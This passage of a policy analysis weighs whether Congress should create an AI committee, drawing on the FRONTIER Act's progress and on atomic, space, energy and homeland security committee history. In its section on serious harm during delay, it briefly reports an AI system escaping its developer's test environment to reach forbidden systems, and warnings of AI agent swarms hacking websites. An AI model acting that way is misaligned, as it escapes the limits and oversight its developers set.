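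The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft, narrowing its limits on state law and strengthening its rules on audits and incident reports, and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. According to Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases, the advocacy group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, also had concerns about the draft but later called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, in a statement on the same site. The sponsors had an interest in publicising praise, but a former opponent's endorsement is good evidence that the revisions mattered. The two sponsors and their staffs did this work without a special committee.

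Progress then slowed. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, a sponsor, had called the situation "a four-alarm fire" when the bill came out. In August he was pressing for a September markup and for new language on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On 19 November, with the bill still in committee, Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service.

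AI companies kept releasing new systems after the bill was introduced. Mistral released Large 4 in late October, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December.

A dedicated committee might have held the markup that Subramanyam wanted. That could have saved several weeks, perhaps a few months, but the bill would then have joined the others waiting for a floor vote, because Johnson was unwilling to act before the election. A bipartisan committee vote on a major safety bill might have put more pressure on him than votes on research programmes and voluntary guidelines did. It is hard to say whether that would have changed his mind, given the president's position.

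Some of the bill's rules would have taken effect only some time after it passed. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write three sets of regulations, including the minimum requirements for developers' safety plans. If the bill had become law on the day it was introduced, that deadline would have fallen on 19 January 2027. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, notes that the July text created the Under Secretary's position in a single line of its definitions section, even though most of the bill depended on that official. An office with so little legal basis could easily miss its deadlines.

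Once in force, however, the law could work much faster than Congress. Licensed outside organisations would assess the largest developers' safety measures. If one of them found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict the model's development or use through a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. This is the most practical answer to the pacing problem, because Congress could pass one good law and correct it when necessary, rather than pass a new law for each new model.

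Some corrections could still require Congress to act. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to its summary, the Under Secretary could raise that threshold, but the summary does not mention authority to lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would probably have to amend the law, and a committee that followed AI closely might notice the problem sooner.

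### Whether serious harm could come during the wait

Nobody can reliably estimate this risk. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident that involves a model in certain ways. The incidents its supporters cited were smaller. The week the bill was introduced, Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that an AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment and reached systems it was "never supposed to touch", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Subramanyam's containment language was a response to what was probably the same event, an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, Hawley and Blumenthal warned of swarms of AI agents hacking public websites. These cases show that developers can lose control of their systems,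 but they don't show how likely a catastrophe is in any given year.

Open-weight models are a more specific reason for urgency. Anyone can download and run such a model, so its developer cannot withdraw it after discovering a danger. Epoch AI estimated in October that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If a closed model develops a dangerous hacking ability, people may be able to download an open model with a similar ability half a year later. A law that took a year to pass would be too late to control the first such open release, though it could still govern later ones.

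Existing law covers some of the harm from AI, as Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst sceptical of new AI rules, argued in testimony for the hearing *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*. He cited a joint statement by the heads of four federal enforcement agencies that their authority covered automated systems, and a 2024 notice from the Massachusetts attorney general that state consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws applied to AI. A company that uses AI to deceive its customers, for example, can still face a fraud claim.

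Those laws work best when someone has already suffered harm and can identify who caused it. They generally do not require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities or report that it escaped control. California, New York and Illinois have passed or introduced bills to fill that gap, which the FRONTIER Act's sponsors want to replace with a national standard. Congressional delay is less dangerous while states can act, and a weak federal law that blocked state action could be worse than having no federal law for a while.

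### Haste and its costs

Laws passed quickly can have serious defects. The House Judiciary Committee, an ordinary committee, worked quickly on the PATRIOT Act and in October 2001 voted 36–0 for a version that was more careful and had more limits on surveillance than the one House leaders brought to the floor instead. Many members had little time to read the leaders' version. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the government had wrongly relied on one section of the act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk.

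The CARES Act created a programme of forgivable loans that saved many businesses, but officials sent out the money before they had good checks against fraud. The Small Business Administration's inspector general later estimated that $64 billion of the loans were potentially fraudulent, although the agency itself thought the true amount was lower. Even so, waiting six months for better controls would have defeated the purpose of an emergency loan. Whether haste is justified depends on how much damage a delay would do, and people disagree about that for AI.

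Some delay is also part of the constitutional design. In *Federalist* No. 62, an essay supporting the Constitution, James Madison argued that a second chamber would protect the country from hasty and constantly changing laws. His argument is a good defence of requiring both chambers to agree, but a weaker one of a chair's power to ignore a bill or of the Senate filibuster, since the Constitution requires neither.

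In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Obernolte and Trahan argued that AI policy had to come from both parties to survive changes in Congress and the presidency. Companies will invest more in complying with a law that they expect to last. Negotiating across parties takes longer than writing a bill with one, but passing a law early achieves little if the next majority repeals it.

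### When a new committee would save time

The speed argument for a new committee may be somewhat stronger in 2027 than in 2026. Democratic leaders in the House will probably be more willing to schedule AI bills, so a slow committee could become the main obstacle there. But the existing committees will have new chairs too, and Trahan already sits on Energy and Commerce, which has the first claim to her bill. That committee has staff and can begin work in January, while a select committee would first need a founding resolution, members, rules and a budget. If leaders asked everyone to wait for the select committee, it could delay the FRONTIER Act.

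Over a longer period, a dedicated committee could be most useful in preparing for a crisis. Solender observed that cross-party cooperation now revives most often in crises, when obstacles that have lasted for years can disappear in days. Leaders then look for ready-made text. The PATRIOT Act included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted before the September 11 attacks, partly because the proposals already existed. A committee that had studied AI, questioned the companies and drafted a bill with both parties could give leaders a better bill than one written in a week. It would not necessarily need the power to report that bill, because leaders can take a draft straight to the floor in an emergency.

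## One chamber or both, temporary or permanent

A committee meant to prepare for a crisis must be created before the crisis begins. How soon Congress could create one and how long it would last depend on the measure used to establish it.

The House could create an AI select committee through the rules package it adopts at the start of each Congress. In January 2021 it established one select committee and renewed others this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 117th Congress (2021-2022)* (2021). But a House select committee ends with its Congress unless the next House renews it, even if its name includes the word "permanent". The House created a Permanent Select Committee on Aging in 1974, and it ended when the House that met in 1993 did not renew it.

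The filibuster makes a Senate select committee harder to create than a House one, but a Senate committee is easier to keep. The Senate treats itself as a continuing body because only about a third of its seats are up at each election, so its resolutions can stay in force until they expire or the Senate repeals them.

A joint committee created by concurrent resolution expires unless the next Congress re-establishes it, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' procedural manual, *House Practice* (2017). Congress readily re-establishes the joint committee that organises presidential inaugurations, but it might not do the same for one with power over a contested industry, especially if different parties controlled the two chambers.

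A joint committee created by statute lasts until Congress repeals the law, and neither chamber alone can change the committee's legal duties. A statute, unlike a resolution, can also require a federal agency to report to the committee regularly. Congress could pass a separate law requiring such reports to a committee that only one chamber had created.

| Founding measure | Who must agree | What happens when a new Congress meets | Who can change the committee's duties |
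|---|---|---|---|
| House resolution | A House majority | It ends unless the House renews it | The House |
| Senate resolution | The Senate, in practice with 60 votes | It can continue | The Senate |
| Concurrent resolution | Both chambers | It ends unless both chambers renew it | Both chambers, or either one if the resolution allows |
| Statute | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber | It continues | Congress, by passing another law |

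Atomic energy is the most useful precedent here because Congress tried three of these forms within a year. After a concurrent resolution failed, the Senate set up its own committee, which wrote the law creating a joint committee that lasted three decades.

### The McMahon committee, 1945–46

On 6 September 1945, a month after the bombing of Hiroshima, Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Michigan Republican, proposed a joint committee to study atomic energy and recommend what to do about it. The Senate approved his concurrent resolution three weeks later without debate, but the House never acted on it. President Truman's allies in the House preferred to keep the subject in standing committees that Democrats controlled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 report on the joint committee Congress eventually created.

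The War Department had drafted the administration's own bill, the May-Johnson bill, which would have created a powerful atomic energy commission with close ties to the military. In the House it went straight to the Military Affairs Committee, which approved it in November. Senators could not agree which committee should take the bill. Some feared that referring it to their own military committee would imply that atomic energy was only for war.

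Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat in his first term, proposed a special committee of the Senate alone, which would avoid both problems. Vandenberg supported him, and the Senate created the committee on 22 October, less than four weeks after approving the joint committee that the House ignored. Some senators wanted 18 members, but Vandenberg argued that a large committee would spread responsibility too widely and that officials would be slower to trust it with secrets, and the Senate settled on 11. The committee could report bills, which was unusual for a temporary committee. Supporters of the May-Johnson bill tried to take the chair by appealing to seniority, but McMahon became chairman.

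The committee met almost daily for five months, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. On 20 December McMahon introduced a new bill that would put atomic energy under a civilian agency. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the bill's security provisions were weak and the military's role too small, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. But by then Truman had privately dropped the May-Johnson bill because it limited the president's power to remove the commissioners. In February 1946 he urged McMahon's committee to get a law enacted "with utmost speed" (Truman 1946).

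The committee reported its bill unanimously that spring, and the Senate passed it on 1 June. In the House, supporters of the May-Johnson bill tried to send it back to the Military Affairs Committee and lost. The House then passed it by more than three votes to one, and Truman signed it on 1 August. The final text was so close to the Senate committee's version that one House negotiator complained that his chamber "had never been given a chance".

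The president signed the law just over nine months after the committee was created, about as long as the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 took to become law after its introduction. This is weak evidence that special committees are fast. The House's standing committee approved its bill within weeks, but the president later stopped supporting that bill. McMahon's committee took longer, heard more evidence and had an acceptable alternative ready. Both chambers passed its bill although only one had created the committee, which is encouraging for anyone who expects a joint committee on AI to fail in the Senate.

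### How the joint committee worked

The 1946 law put nuclear technology under the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency with five commissioners, and set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the AEC. Only one section of the long law dealt with the committee, and neither chamber debated it much. Congress might create an AI committee the same way today, in a bill that the White House wanted for other reasons.

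Section 15 of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gave the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy nine senators and nine representatives. No more than five members from either chamber could belong to the same party, so no party could hold more than ten of the 18 seats. Every bill relating primarily to atomic energy went to this committee. Its senators reported bills to the Senate, and its representatives reported them to the House. The committee could subpoena witnesses and documents and hire its own experts.

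The law left much else open, including which chamber would supply the chair and exactly how bills would reach the floor. The committee worked out a routine over time:

1. The chair and the senior minority member introduced the administration's request.
2. The committee held hearings and wrote a clean bill.
3. It sent identical reports to the House and the Senate.
4. One chamber passed the bill, and the other usually accepted the same text or settled the differences in a brief exchange of amendments.

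From 1958 to 1977, only four of the annual bills authorising the Atomic Energy Commission's work needed a conference committee, and the negotiators for those four came from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. With a joint committee on AI, Congress could similarly avoid considering a bill in separate House and Senate committees and then negotiating between two versions.

The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Because the duty covered current business, members learned about decisions while they could still influence them. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and required every other agency to supply any atomic information the committee requested. Herbert Jasper, who studied the committee for the Congressional Research Service in 1975, thought the AEC might have ignored its duty if it had appeared only in a resolution.

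The committee kept its information secret, even from other members of Congress. Stuart Symington, a long-serving member of the Senate Armed Services Committee, did not learn how many atomic weapons the military had until after he joined the joint committee in 1971. Members who lacked the facts had little basis for challenging the committee's bills and rarely amended them.

The committee often influenced the AEC without passing a law. From 1951 the agency had to bring certain decisions to the committee and wait before carrying them out, including a 30-day wait for agreements to share atomic data with other countries. Before the Senate confirmed John McCone as head of the AEC, the committee got assurances that he shared its view of how to run the agency. He later sided with the committee against the president's budget policies. In a 1962 article, H. L. Nieburg listed the achievements that people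 credited to the committee, including the decision to build the hydrogen bomb and almost every advance in domestic civilian nuclear power.

In the standard study, *The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1961), Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal judged the committee probably the most powerful in the country's history, but found that it came to use its powers only gradually. It was fairly passive from 1947 to 1949. It began to lead late in 1949, soon after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and from 1955 to 1958 it fought openly with the Eisenhower administration over policy and access to information. An AI committee with the same formal powers might use them much less, particularly if its members disagreed.

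Green and Rosenthal also saw a drawback to a joint committee. Two committees working separately give Congress two versions of a bill to compare, and each may catch the other's mistakes. The joint committee gave both chambers the same text from the start. It also settled many important questions in negotiations with the executive branch, where the public and most of Congress could not follow them.

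### Why Congress abolished it

Most of the committee's members wanted the United States to develop nuclear power quickly. Green and Rosenthal considered this shared mission more important to the committee's success than its unusual structure. This shared enthusiasm also made the committee a poor critic of the AEC. A sceptical committee might have objected to the agency's conflict of interest in both promoting nuclear power and regulating its safety.

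Some of the committee's own members criticised it. Craig Hosmer, a California Republican, complained in 1960 that nobody was sure which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the AEC. Symington was shocked by how close the committee was to the agency and to the Pentagon, and especially by the influence of Hyman Rickover, the admiral who led the nuclear submarine programme. In 1976 the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". Power Magazine, a trade publication for the electricity industry, later described Congress's decision to involve itself in the programme as "a major mistake" that blurred executive and legislative authority.

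Congress dismantled the system in stages. In 1974 it replaced the AEC with two agencies, one to regulate nuclear power and one to do energy research. The House also gave its Interior Committee oversight of civilian nuclear energy, so the joint committee lost its monopoly over the subject before it was abolished. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), argued that changes like these mattered because they let opponents of nuclear power take their case to other committees.

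In January 1977 the House used its new rules to strip the committee of its power to handle bills. In August Congress voted to abolish it, and the law (U.S. Congress, 1977) took effect when the president approved it on 20 September. The committee's work passed to the ordinary committees of each chamber. This sequence shows that a statute gives a committee only limited protection. The House could not repeal the committee's legal duties alone, but the Constitution lets each chamber set its own rules, so the House could stop sending it bills.

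Congress abolished the committee partly because of a disagreement over policy. The New York Times reported in January 1977 that liberals in the House majority wanted to slow nuclear development and pay more attention to the environment, public health and the spread of weapons. A committee with the same design might have survived if it had shared those aims. Still, the committee had lasted 30 years with no scheduled review, and Congress replaced it only after its critics had become a majority.

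### How far nuclear technology resembles AI

Slotkin wants Congress to handle AI "just as we did with nuclear energy in the 1940s". The main difficulty with the comparison is who controls the technology. The 1946 act gave the government ownership of all fissionable material, such as plutonium, and of every plant able to produce enough of it for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could run the plants only under contract. The joint committee could therefore ask the agency that controlled the material and the plants what was technically possible.

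In 1946 the government owned the nuclear technology it wanted to examine. Frontier AI is built by private companies, which decide what to train next and learn first what a new model can do, so the government needs a law to guarantee access. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, introduced one such bill, the ATOMIC Act, in 2026. KSL's *Can we keep AI from risking national security?* (2026) reports that it would have the Energy Department's national laboratories test the largest developers' models for nuclear risks before public release, while protecting the companies' trade secrets. Some of those laboratories once belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission.

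| Power of the atomic energy committee | Did it depend on the government monopoly? | What an AI committee could expect |
|---|---|---|
| Sole right to receive bills on its subject | No | The same, if the existing committees gave way |
| Reporting one text to both chambers | No | The same, if it were a joint committee with power to report bills |
| Being kept "fully and currently informed" | Largely | An agency could pass on only what it knew, so companies would have to report to the agency first |
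| Privileged access to secrets | Yes | Useful for classified military and intelligence work, much less so for commercial models |
| Influence over the agency's programmes | Yes | Some control over regulators and federal purchases, little over what companies choose to build |

The committee's powers over bills would transfer best, because they came from Congress's own rules and Congress could write similar rules for AI. Its powers over information and programmes would transfer badly unless Congress also passed a disclosure law. The reporting requirements in the FRONTIER Act would help, because the agency that received the reports could share them with an AI committee. A subpoena could fill some gaps, but members would have to know what to ask for.

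One of the committee's strongest tools is no longer available in its old form, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision without passing a law. Congress can still require an agency to notify a committee and wait before acting, which gives members time to object and try to pass a law to stop it.

Members of Congress would also defer less to an AI committee than they did to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that few members knew or cared much about the details of atomic energy, so they usually followed the joint committee. AI already affects jobs, schools and electricity bills in every member's district, and the standing committees have their own AI legislation. The 1946 rule for referring bills might not settle many disputes over which committee should get a bill. For example,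 a bill about AI in hiring could relate primarily to AI or primarily to employment, and the chairs of both committees could make a good case for taking it.

The comparison is closer after 1954, when Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors under AEC licences. From then on the committee oversaw a growing private industry through a federal regulator, which is roughly what an AI committee would do. Most of the criticism that it was too close to the industry also dates from this period. Giving the same members responsibility for both the industry's success and its safety was therefore enough to make the committee lose its independence, even without government ownership.

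Gallego's proposal would give an AI committee a similar double task, studying both safeguards and ways to keep the United States ahead. Capture is not inevitable, because AI companies already have organised critics and Congress is divided about the technology. A committee whose members all wanted a pause in AI development would have the opposite bias, but it might be as bad at hearing objections as the atomic energy committee was.

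### Choosing between one chamber and two

Congress declined in 2004 to copy the atomic energy model for overseeing the intelligence agencies. The 9/11 Commission had suggested a joint committee of this kind, but the Senate left the idea out when it reorganised its committees that autumn. A senior Republican aide told Roll Call that "nobody wants to serve on a joint committee" (*Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again*, 2004). The article reported that each chamber had spent decades taking back authority from joint committees, and that the few remaining ones had almost no role in legislation.

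The aide may have confused cause and effect, because members have little reason to want a seat on a committee that cannot report bills. The atomic energy committee could report bills, and its members did not have to give up another assignment to join. Senior members competed to serve on it and stayed for years. If Congress gave a joint AI committee similar power and let its members keep their other assignments, it would probably find willing members.

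The chambers' reluctance to share authority and the possibility of divided control are more serious obstacles. One party always held both the House and the Senate while the atomic energy committee existed, so nobody knows how such a committee would work if different parties controlled the chambers. Democrats will hold both in 2027, but the 2028 election could change that. A joint committee whose two halves answered to rival leaders might not agree on any text, and by then each chamber might have let its own expertise on AI decline.

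For these reasons a House select committee looks like the better way to start. It could begin drafting legislation early in 2027 while supporters of the joint committees that Van Hollen and Slotkin proposed looked for Republican votes. Congress followed that order in 1945 and 1946, except that the first committee was in the Senate. The weakness of the plan is that the Senate could ignore a House committee's work, and an AI bill in 2027 may not have an impatient president behind it, as McMahon's bill did.

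### An end date or a permanent committee

An end date would make the committee easier to create, because the existing chairs would give up jurisdiction only temporarily. It also suits a committee with one defined job, as Vandenberg argued in 1945 when he said the Senate was creating a special committee for a special task and should finish that task as rapidly as it properly could. An end date also forces a review. If the atomic energy committee had needed renewal every few years, its critics would have had regular chances to demand changes without first winning control of the House. And AI may become so common in every industry that a separate committee for it makes little sense.

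The argument for a permanent committee begins with how fast AI changes. When McMahon explained his bill to the Senate, he said Congress must be "ready to adapt it continuously to changing circumstances", and an AI law will need the same attention. A temporary committee could write the law and then disband before the first regulations took effect, leaving oversight to members who had not studied the subject. Skilled staff may also be unwilling to leave good jobs for a post that ends in two years, and a company under investigation could delay its answers until the committee expired.

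The atomic energy committee's history supports letting an AI committee last more than one Congress. It was fairly passive for its first three years. Had it been limited to two years, it would have ended before it had much influence, and Congress might have concluded that the idea had failed. Yet the qualities that later made it effective, such as its members' long service and close knowledge of the agency, also made it less willing to criticise the agency.

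A renewable term is a reasonable compromise. A House resolution creating the committee can last only one Congress, so the House would have to decide in January 2029 whether to continue it. A statute could set a longer term, perhaps six years, limit how long any member could serve, and require a public report each year. The atomic energy committee was nearly 30 years old, and many members of Congress had stopped trusting it, when a 1974 bill, preserved in the Ford Presidential Library, called on it to report annually to both chambers.

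## Committees that could write the law themselves

An AI committee's influence will depend on its powers as well as its lifespan. The power to report bills threatens existing chairs most, because it lets a committee send legislation to the full chamber without those chairs' help.

Congress seldom gives a temporary committee the power to write legislation. The House created more than 40 select committees between 1946 and 2017, according to House Practice's *Select Committees* (2017), and most could only investigate or make recommendations. The Congressional Research Service's *House Ad Hoc Select Committees with Legislative Authority* (2009) counted only four temporary House committees since 1974 that could report bills. Supporters of each gave much the same reason, which also applies to AI today: several standing committees claimed the subject, and the House could not legislate efficiently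 through all of them.

### Three ways to grant the power

House rules already allow the Speaker to refer a bill to a temporary committee that the House has approved. It is harder to decide what role to give the standing committees that would otherwise have received the bill, and Congress has tried three approaches.

| Method | Who writes the text | Can a standing committee hold up the bill? | Examples |
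|---|---|---|---|
| Move the subject to the new committee | The new committee | No | Space, 1958; offshore oil, 1975 |
| Share the subject | The new committee and the standing committees, each on the bills it receives | Yes, if the Speaker makes it the lead committee | Homeland security, 2003 |
| Let standing committees act first, by a deadline | The standing committees, after which the select committee assembles one bill | Only until the deadline | Energy, 1977; homeland security, 2002 |

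Moving all AI legislation to a new committee lets one group of members write a single bill, but it takes the most jurisdiction from existing chairs. It can also waste expertise, because the new committee would have to learn about medical devices before it could regulate AI in hospitals. Sharing jurisdiction takes almost nothing from the chairs, so they accept it more easily, but the new committee may end up with little to do.

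Under the deadline method, the standing committee chairs still write the first draft but can no longer stop a bill by ignoring it. Much then depends on whether the select committee may change the standing committees' text. The House did not allow this in 1977 but did in 2002.

A select committee could also draft a bill and send it to the standing committees for review, an option Obernolte left open in 2025. The Congressional Research Service found that the House had not used that sequence since it rewrote its referral rules in 1974.

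### The space committees of 1958

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, responded by holding hearings in an ordinary committee, through his subcommittee of Armed Services. The hearings began on 25 November and lasted six weeks, and 73 expert witnesses gave more than 1,300 pages of testimony, according to NASA's *60 years ago*. The Senate therefore knew a good deal about rockets and satellites before it had a space committee.

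Johnson proposed a special committee on 5 February 1958. He told the Senate that space cut across the work of many committees, as atomic energy had in 1945, when a special committee had been the right choice. His resolution, printed in the Congressional Record (1958), provided for seven Democrats and six Republicans, drawn from five standing committees and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The committee could issue subpoenas and spend up to $50,000. It had to report by 1 June, or as soon as practical after that, and would dissolve after filing its final report.

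The resolution sent every space bill to the new committee, including any the Senate had already referred elsewhere. That covered a space research bill that Ralph Yarborough of Texas introduced the same day and that went to the Commerce Committee. The Senate created the special committee on 6 February, with support from the Republican leader, William Knowland.

Johnson chaired the special committee himself and recommended many of the chairs and senior minority members of the affected committees for its other seats, according to the National Archives. The chairs who joined gave up control of space bills but could still vote on them there.

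The House created its own select committee on 5 March, according to the National Archives. It also had 13 members, seven of them Democrats. John McCormack, the House majority leader, chaired it, and Joseph Martin, the Republican leader, was the senior minority member. The committee could report "by bill or otherwise".

Both committees started from a proposal that President Eisenhower sent Congress on 2 April. According to an oral history from NASA (2023), Paul Dembling, the chief lawyer at the government's existing aviation research agency, had played a leading part in drafting it. The committees then changed it. The Senate wanted a strong board to set space policy, and the final law included a council chaired by the president. The law also created NASA as a civilian agency and defined its relationship with the Defense Department.

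The House passed its version on 2 June, and the Senate passed its own two weeks later. Negotiators settled the differences in July, and Eisenhower signed the law on the 29th.

By then both committees had become permanent. The House made its committee permanent on 21 July and the Senate did the same three days later, according to the National Archives' *Congress and the Early Exploration of Space*. In February, Johnson had called the Senate's committee "merely a temporary study committee". The House's new committee was the first standing committee it had created for an entirely new subject since 1892, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *History of the Committee*.

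Two of the standing committees with the best claims to AI owe part of their jurisdiction to temporary committees that Congress set up to deal with space. The House's space committee grew into the Science Committee, which marked up ten AI bills in June 2026. The Senate abolished its space committee in 1977 and gave the work to the new Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

### The energy committee of 1977

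When Jimmy Carter became president in 1977, Americans were worried about oil prices and shortages, and responsibility for energy was split among House committees. Speaker Thomas "Tip" O'Neill wanted a standing energy committee but could not persuade the House to create one, so he negotiated a temporary one. The House created the Ad Hoc Committee on Energy by voice vote on 21 April, the day after Carter presented his energy plan to Congress.

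The committee had 40 members, 27 Democrats and 13 Republicans. Thirty came from four standing committees with large stakes in energy, and five members chaired standing committees. O'Neill gave the chair to Thomas "Lud" Ashley of Ohio, a senior Democrat who had never led a standing committee. The Republican leader, John Rhodes, promised to appoint Republicans who wanted legislation.

O'Neill explained the procedure in a letter to every member, which the Congressional Research Service reprints. The House largely followed it:

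1. On 2 May the majority leader, Jim Wright, introduced Carter's plan as a single bill. O'Neill divided it among five standing committees and gave them until 13 July.
2. The standing committees held hearings and marked up their own parts. Meanwhile the ad hoc committee held three hearings and 21 briefings, some of which included the standing committees' staff. O'Neill gave the Commerce Committee five extra days.
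3. On 20 July Ashley put the results into one new bill. The ad hoc committee could not alter the standing committees' text, but it could recommend amendments for the House to vote on. It agreed on 23 in three days and reported the bill 26–14.
4. The Rules Committee heard almost 12 hours of testimony, then allowed votes on those amendments, 11 from individual members and a complete Republican alternative.
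5. The House debated the bill for five days and passed it on 5 August, 244–177.

The ad hoc committee was less open than this procedure suggests. Its Democrats met privately the day before each session to decide which amendments they would accept, and Republicans complained that they had no real part in these decisions. The committee produced a single bill, but the majority's leaders still had to win the votes for it. On the last day of debate, the House rejected the committee Republicans' alternative 147–273, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > House > Vote 479*. A motion to send the bill back to the committee and remove a tax on crude oil failed more narrowly, 203–219, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > House > Vote 481*.

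The Senate then split the plan into five bills, and the two chambers took almost a year to negotiate a compromise. The same 25 House negotiators, all from the ad hoc committee, worked on all five bills and helped the House hold the package together. Members on both sides expected the bill on natural gas prices to fail if the House voted on it separately. House leaders therefore needed a single vote on the whole package, and won the deciding procedural vote by 207 to 206. Carter signed the bills on 9 November 1978. Congressional Quarterly called what survived "remnants" of the original plan.

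The committee expired, and its supporters could not replace it with a permanent one. In 1980 a House panel led by Jerry Patterson of California proposed a single energy committee, but the House chose a much weaker plan by 300 votes to 111. Of the 22 standing committee chairs, 19 opposed Patterson's proposal, according to Time's *How the House beat a bid to create a single energy committee*. Opponents of the single committee had warned other chairs that if the House took one committee's powers, it could take theirs next. The Commerce Committee became the lead committee on energy and was renamed Energy and Commerce. It now has the first claim to jurisdiction over the FRONTIER Act.

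### The homeland security committees of 2002 and 2003

On 6 June 2002 President George W. Bush proposed a Department of Homeland Security combining all or part of 22 agencies. Republican leaders in the House copied parts of O'Neill's method but gave the standing committees much less time and control.

The House created its Select Committee on Homeland Security by voice vote on 19 June. Its five Republicans and four Democrats all came from their parties' leadership teams, and the majority leader, Dick Armey, chaired it. On 24 June Armey introduced Bush's bill, and the Speaker referred it to twelve standing and permanent select committees with a deadline of 12 July. Those committees sent their recommendations to the new committee, which could accept or reject them.

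In the debate recorded in *Establishing the Select Committee on Homeland Security* (Congressional Record, 2002), Rules Committee chair David Dreier cited the energy committee as the model and said the new committee would work like a conference committee among the standing committees. Steny Hoyer, a Maryland Democrat, called the timetable a "rush to judgment". He calculated that the standing committees would have about nine legislative days to consider a reorganisation affecting more than 160,000 federal employees.

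The select committee heard from the standing committees' chairs and senior minority members, then finished its markup in one day, 19 July. It rejected many of the standing committees' changes, stayed close to the White House plan and approved the bill 5–4 along party lines. Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat on the committee, complained that it had ignored even unanimous recommendations and called the standing committees' work an "exercise in futility", according to PBS NewsHour's *House Readies Republican Homeland Security Bill* (2002). A week later the House passed the bill 295–132, with many Democratic votes.

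The Senate took much longer, mainly because senators disagreed about the new department's personnel rules. After the November election, enough senators accepted what Bush wanted. The Senate passed an amended bill 90–9, the House agreed to it, and Bush signed it on 25 November.

In January 2003 the House created a second committee with the same name but a different design. It had 50 members, 27 of them Republicans, and almost $11 million to spend over two years. It could report bills, but the standing committees kept their jurisdiction and the Speaker decided which bills it would receive. He sent it only seven measures. It was the lead committee on two bills, and neither became law. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the committee seemed to be at a disadvantage compared with the standing committees, which held their own hearings on the new department.

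The Speaker, Dennis Hastert, filled many of the Republican seats with committee chairs. Christopher Cox, who led the new committee, called them an "all-star team", according to Government Executive's *GOP, Dems fill slots on House homeland security panel* (2003). Pelosi, by then the Democratic leader, appointed few of the top Democrats on those chairs' committees. The new committee also had to recommend whether the House should reorganise its committees to deal with homeland security, so nine chairs were helping to advise the House on whether to reduce their own power.

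The House made its homeland security committee permanent on 4 January 2005, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Committee History*, although other committees kept much of their authority over the Department of Homeland Security's agencies. The temporary committee had shared jurisdiction and produced few laws, but it gave the House two years to decide whether it wanted a standing committee.

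### How much time the committees saved

The table counts days from each committee's creation. It includes the 1975 committee on offshore oil and gas because it was more independent of the standing committees than the later energy and homeland security committees were, yet took the longest.

| Committee | Created | Days until the House passed the bill | Days until it became law |
|---|---|---|---|
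| Senate space committee | 6 February 1958 | 116 | 173 |
| House space committee | 5 March 1958 | 89 | 146 |
| House offshore oil and gas committee | 22 April 1975 | 456 | 1,245 |
| House energy committee | 21 April 1977 | 106 | 567 |
| House homeland security committee | 19 June 2002 | 37 | 159 |

House Practice gives 25 March as the date the House created its space committee, which would make both figures for that committee 20 days shorter. The Senate passed its own space bill 130 days after creating its committee. The first figure for offshore oil counts to July 1976, when the House passed a bill that never became law.

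The offshore committee missed its first deadline, and the House extended it twice. The House and Senate negotiated a compromise in 1976, but the House sent it back by 198 votes to 194, and the bill died when that Congress ended. The House had to re-create the committee in January 1977 and pass a new bill. The original bill had come from the committee's own chair, whereas the space, energy and homeland security committees each worked on a plan from a president who wanted a law soon. The comparison suggests that control over a bill does not by itself make Congress act quickly, though five committees are too few to prove much.

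Deadlines probably saved more time than the select committees did. In 1977 the standing committees had ten weeks, and the ad hoc committee needed three days for its markup. In 2002 the standing committees had 18 days, and the select committee needed one day. The Speaker can set deadlines without creating a select committee. Before January 1977, House rules let the Speaker set them only for some committees. That month the House extended the Speaker's power to cover the first committee that receives a bill.

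The select committees were most useful for combining many pieces into one bill. Without them, several committees could have reported competing versions, leaving the party's leaders or the Rules Committee to choose among them. A select committee can make those choices in a public markup, with a recorded vote, and its members then understand the whole bill well enough to negotiate with the Senate. That is an advantage for a law that falls under many committees' jurisdictions, even if the majority settles some of the choices in private.

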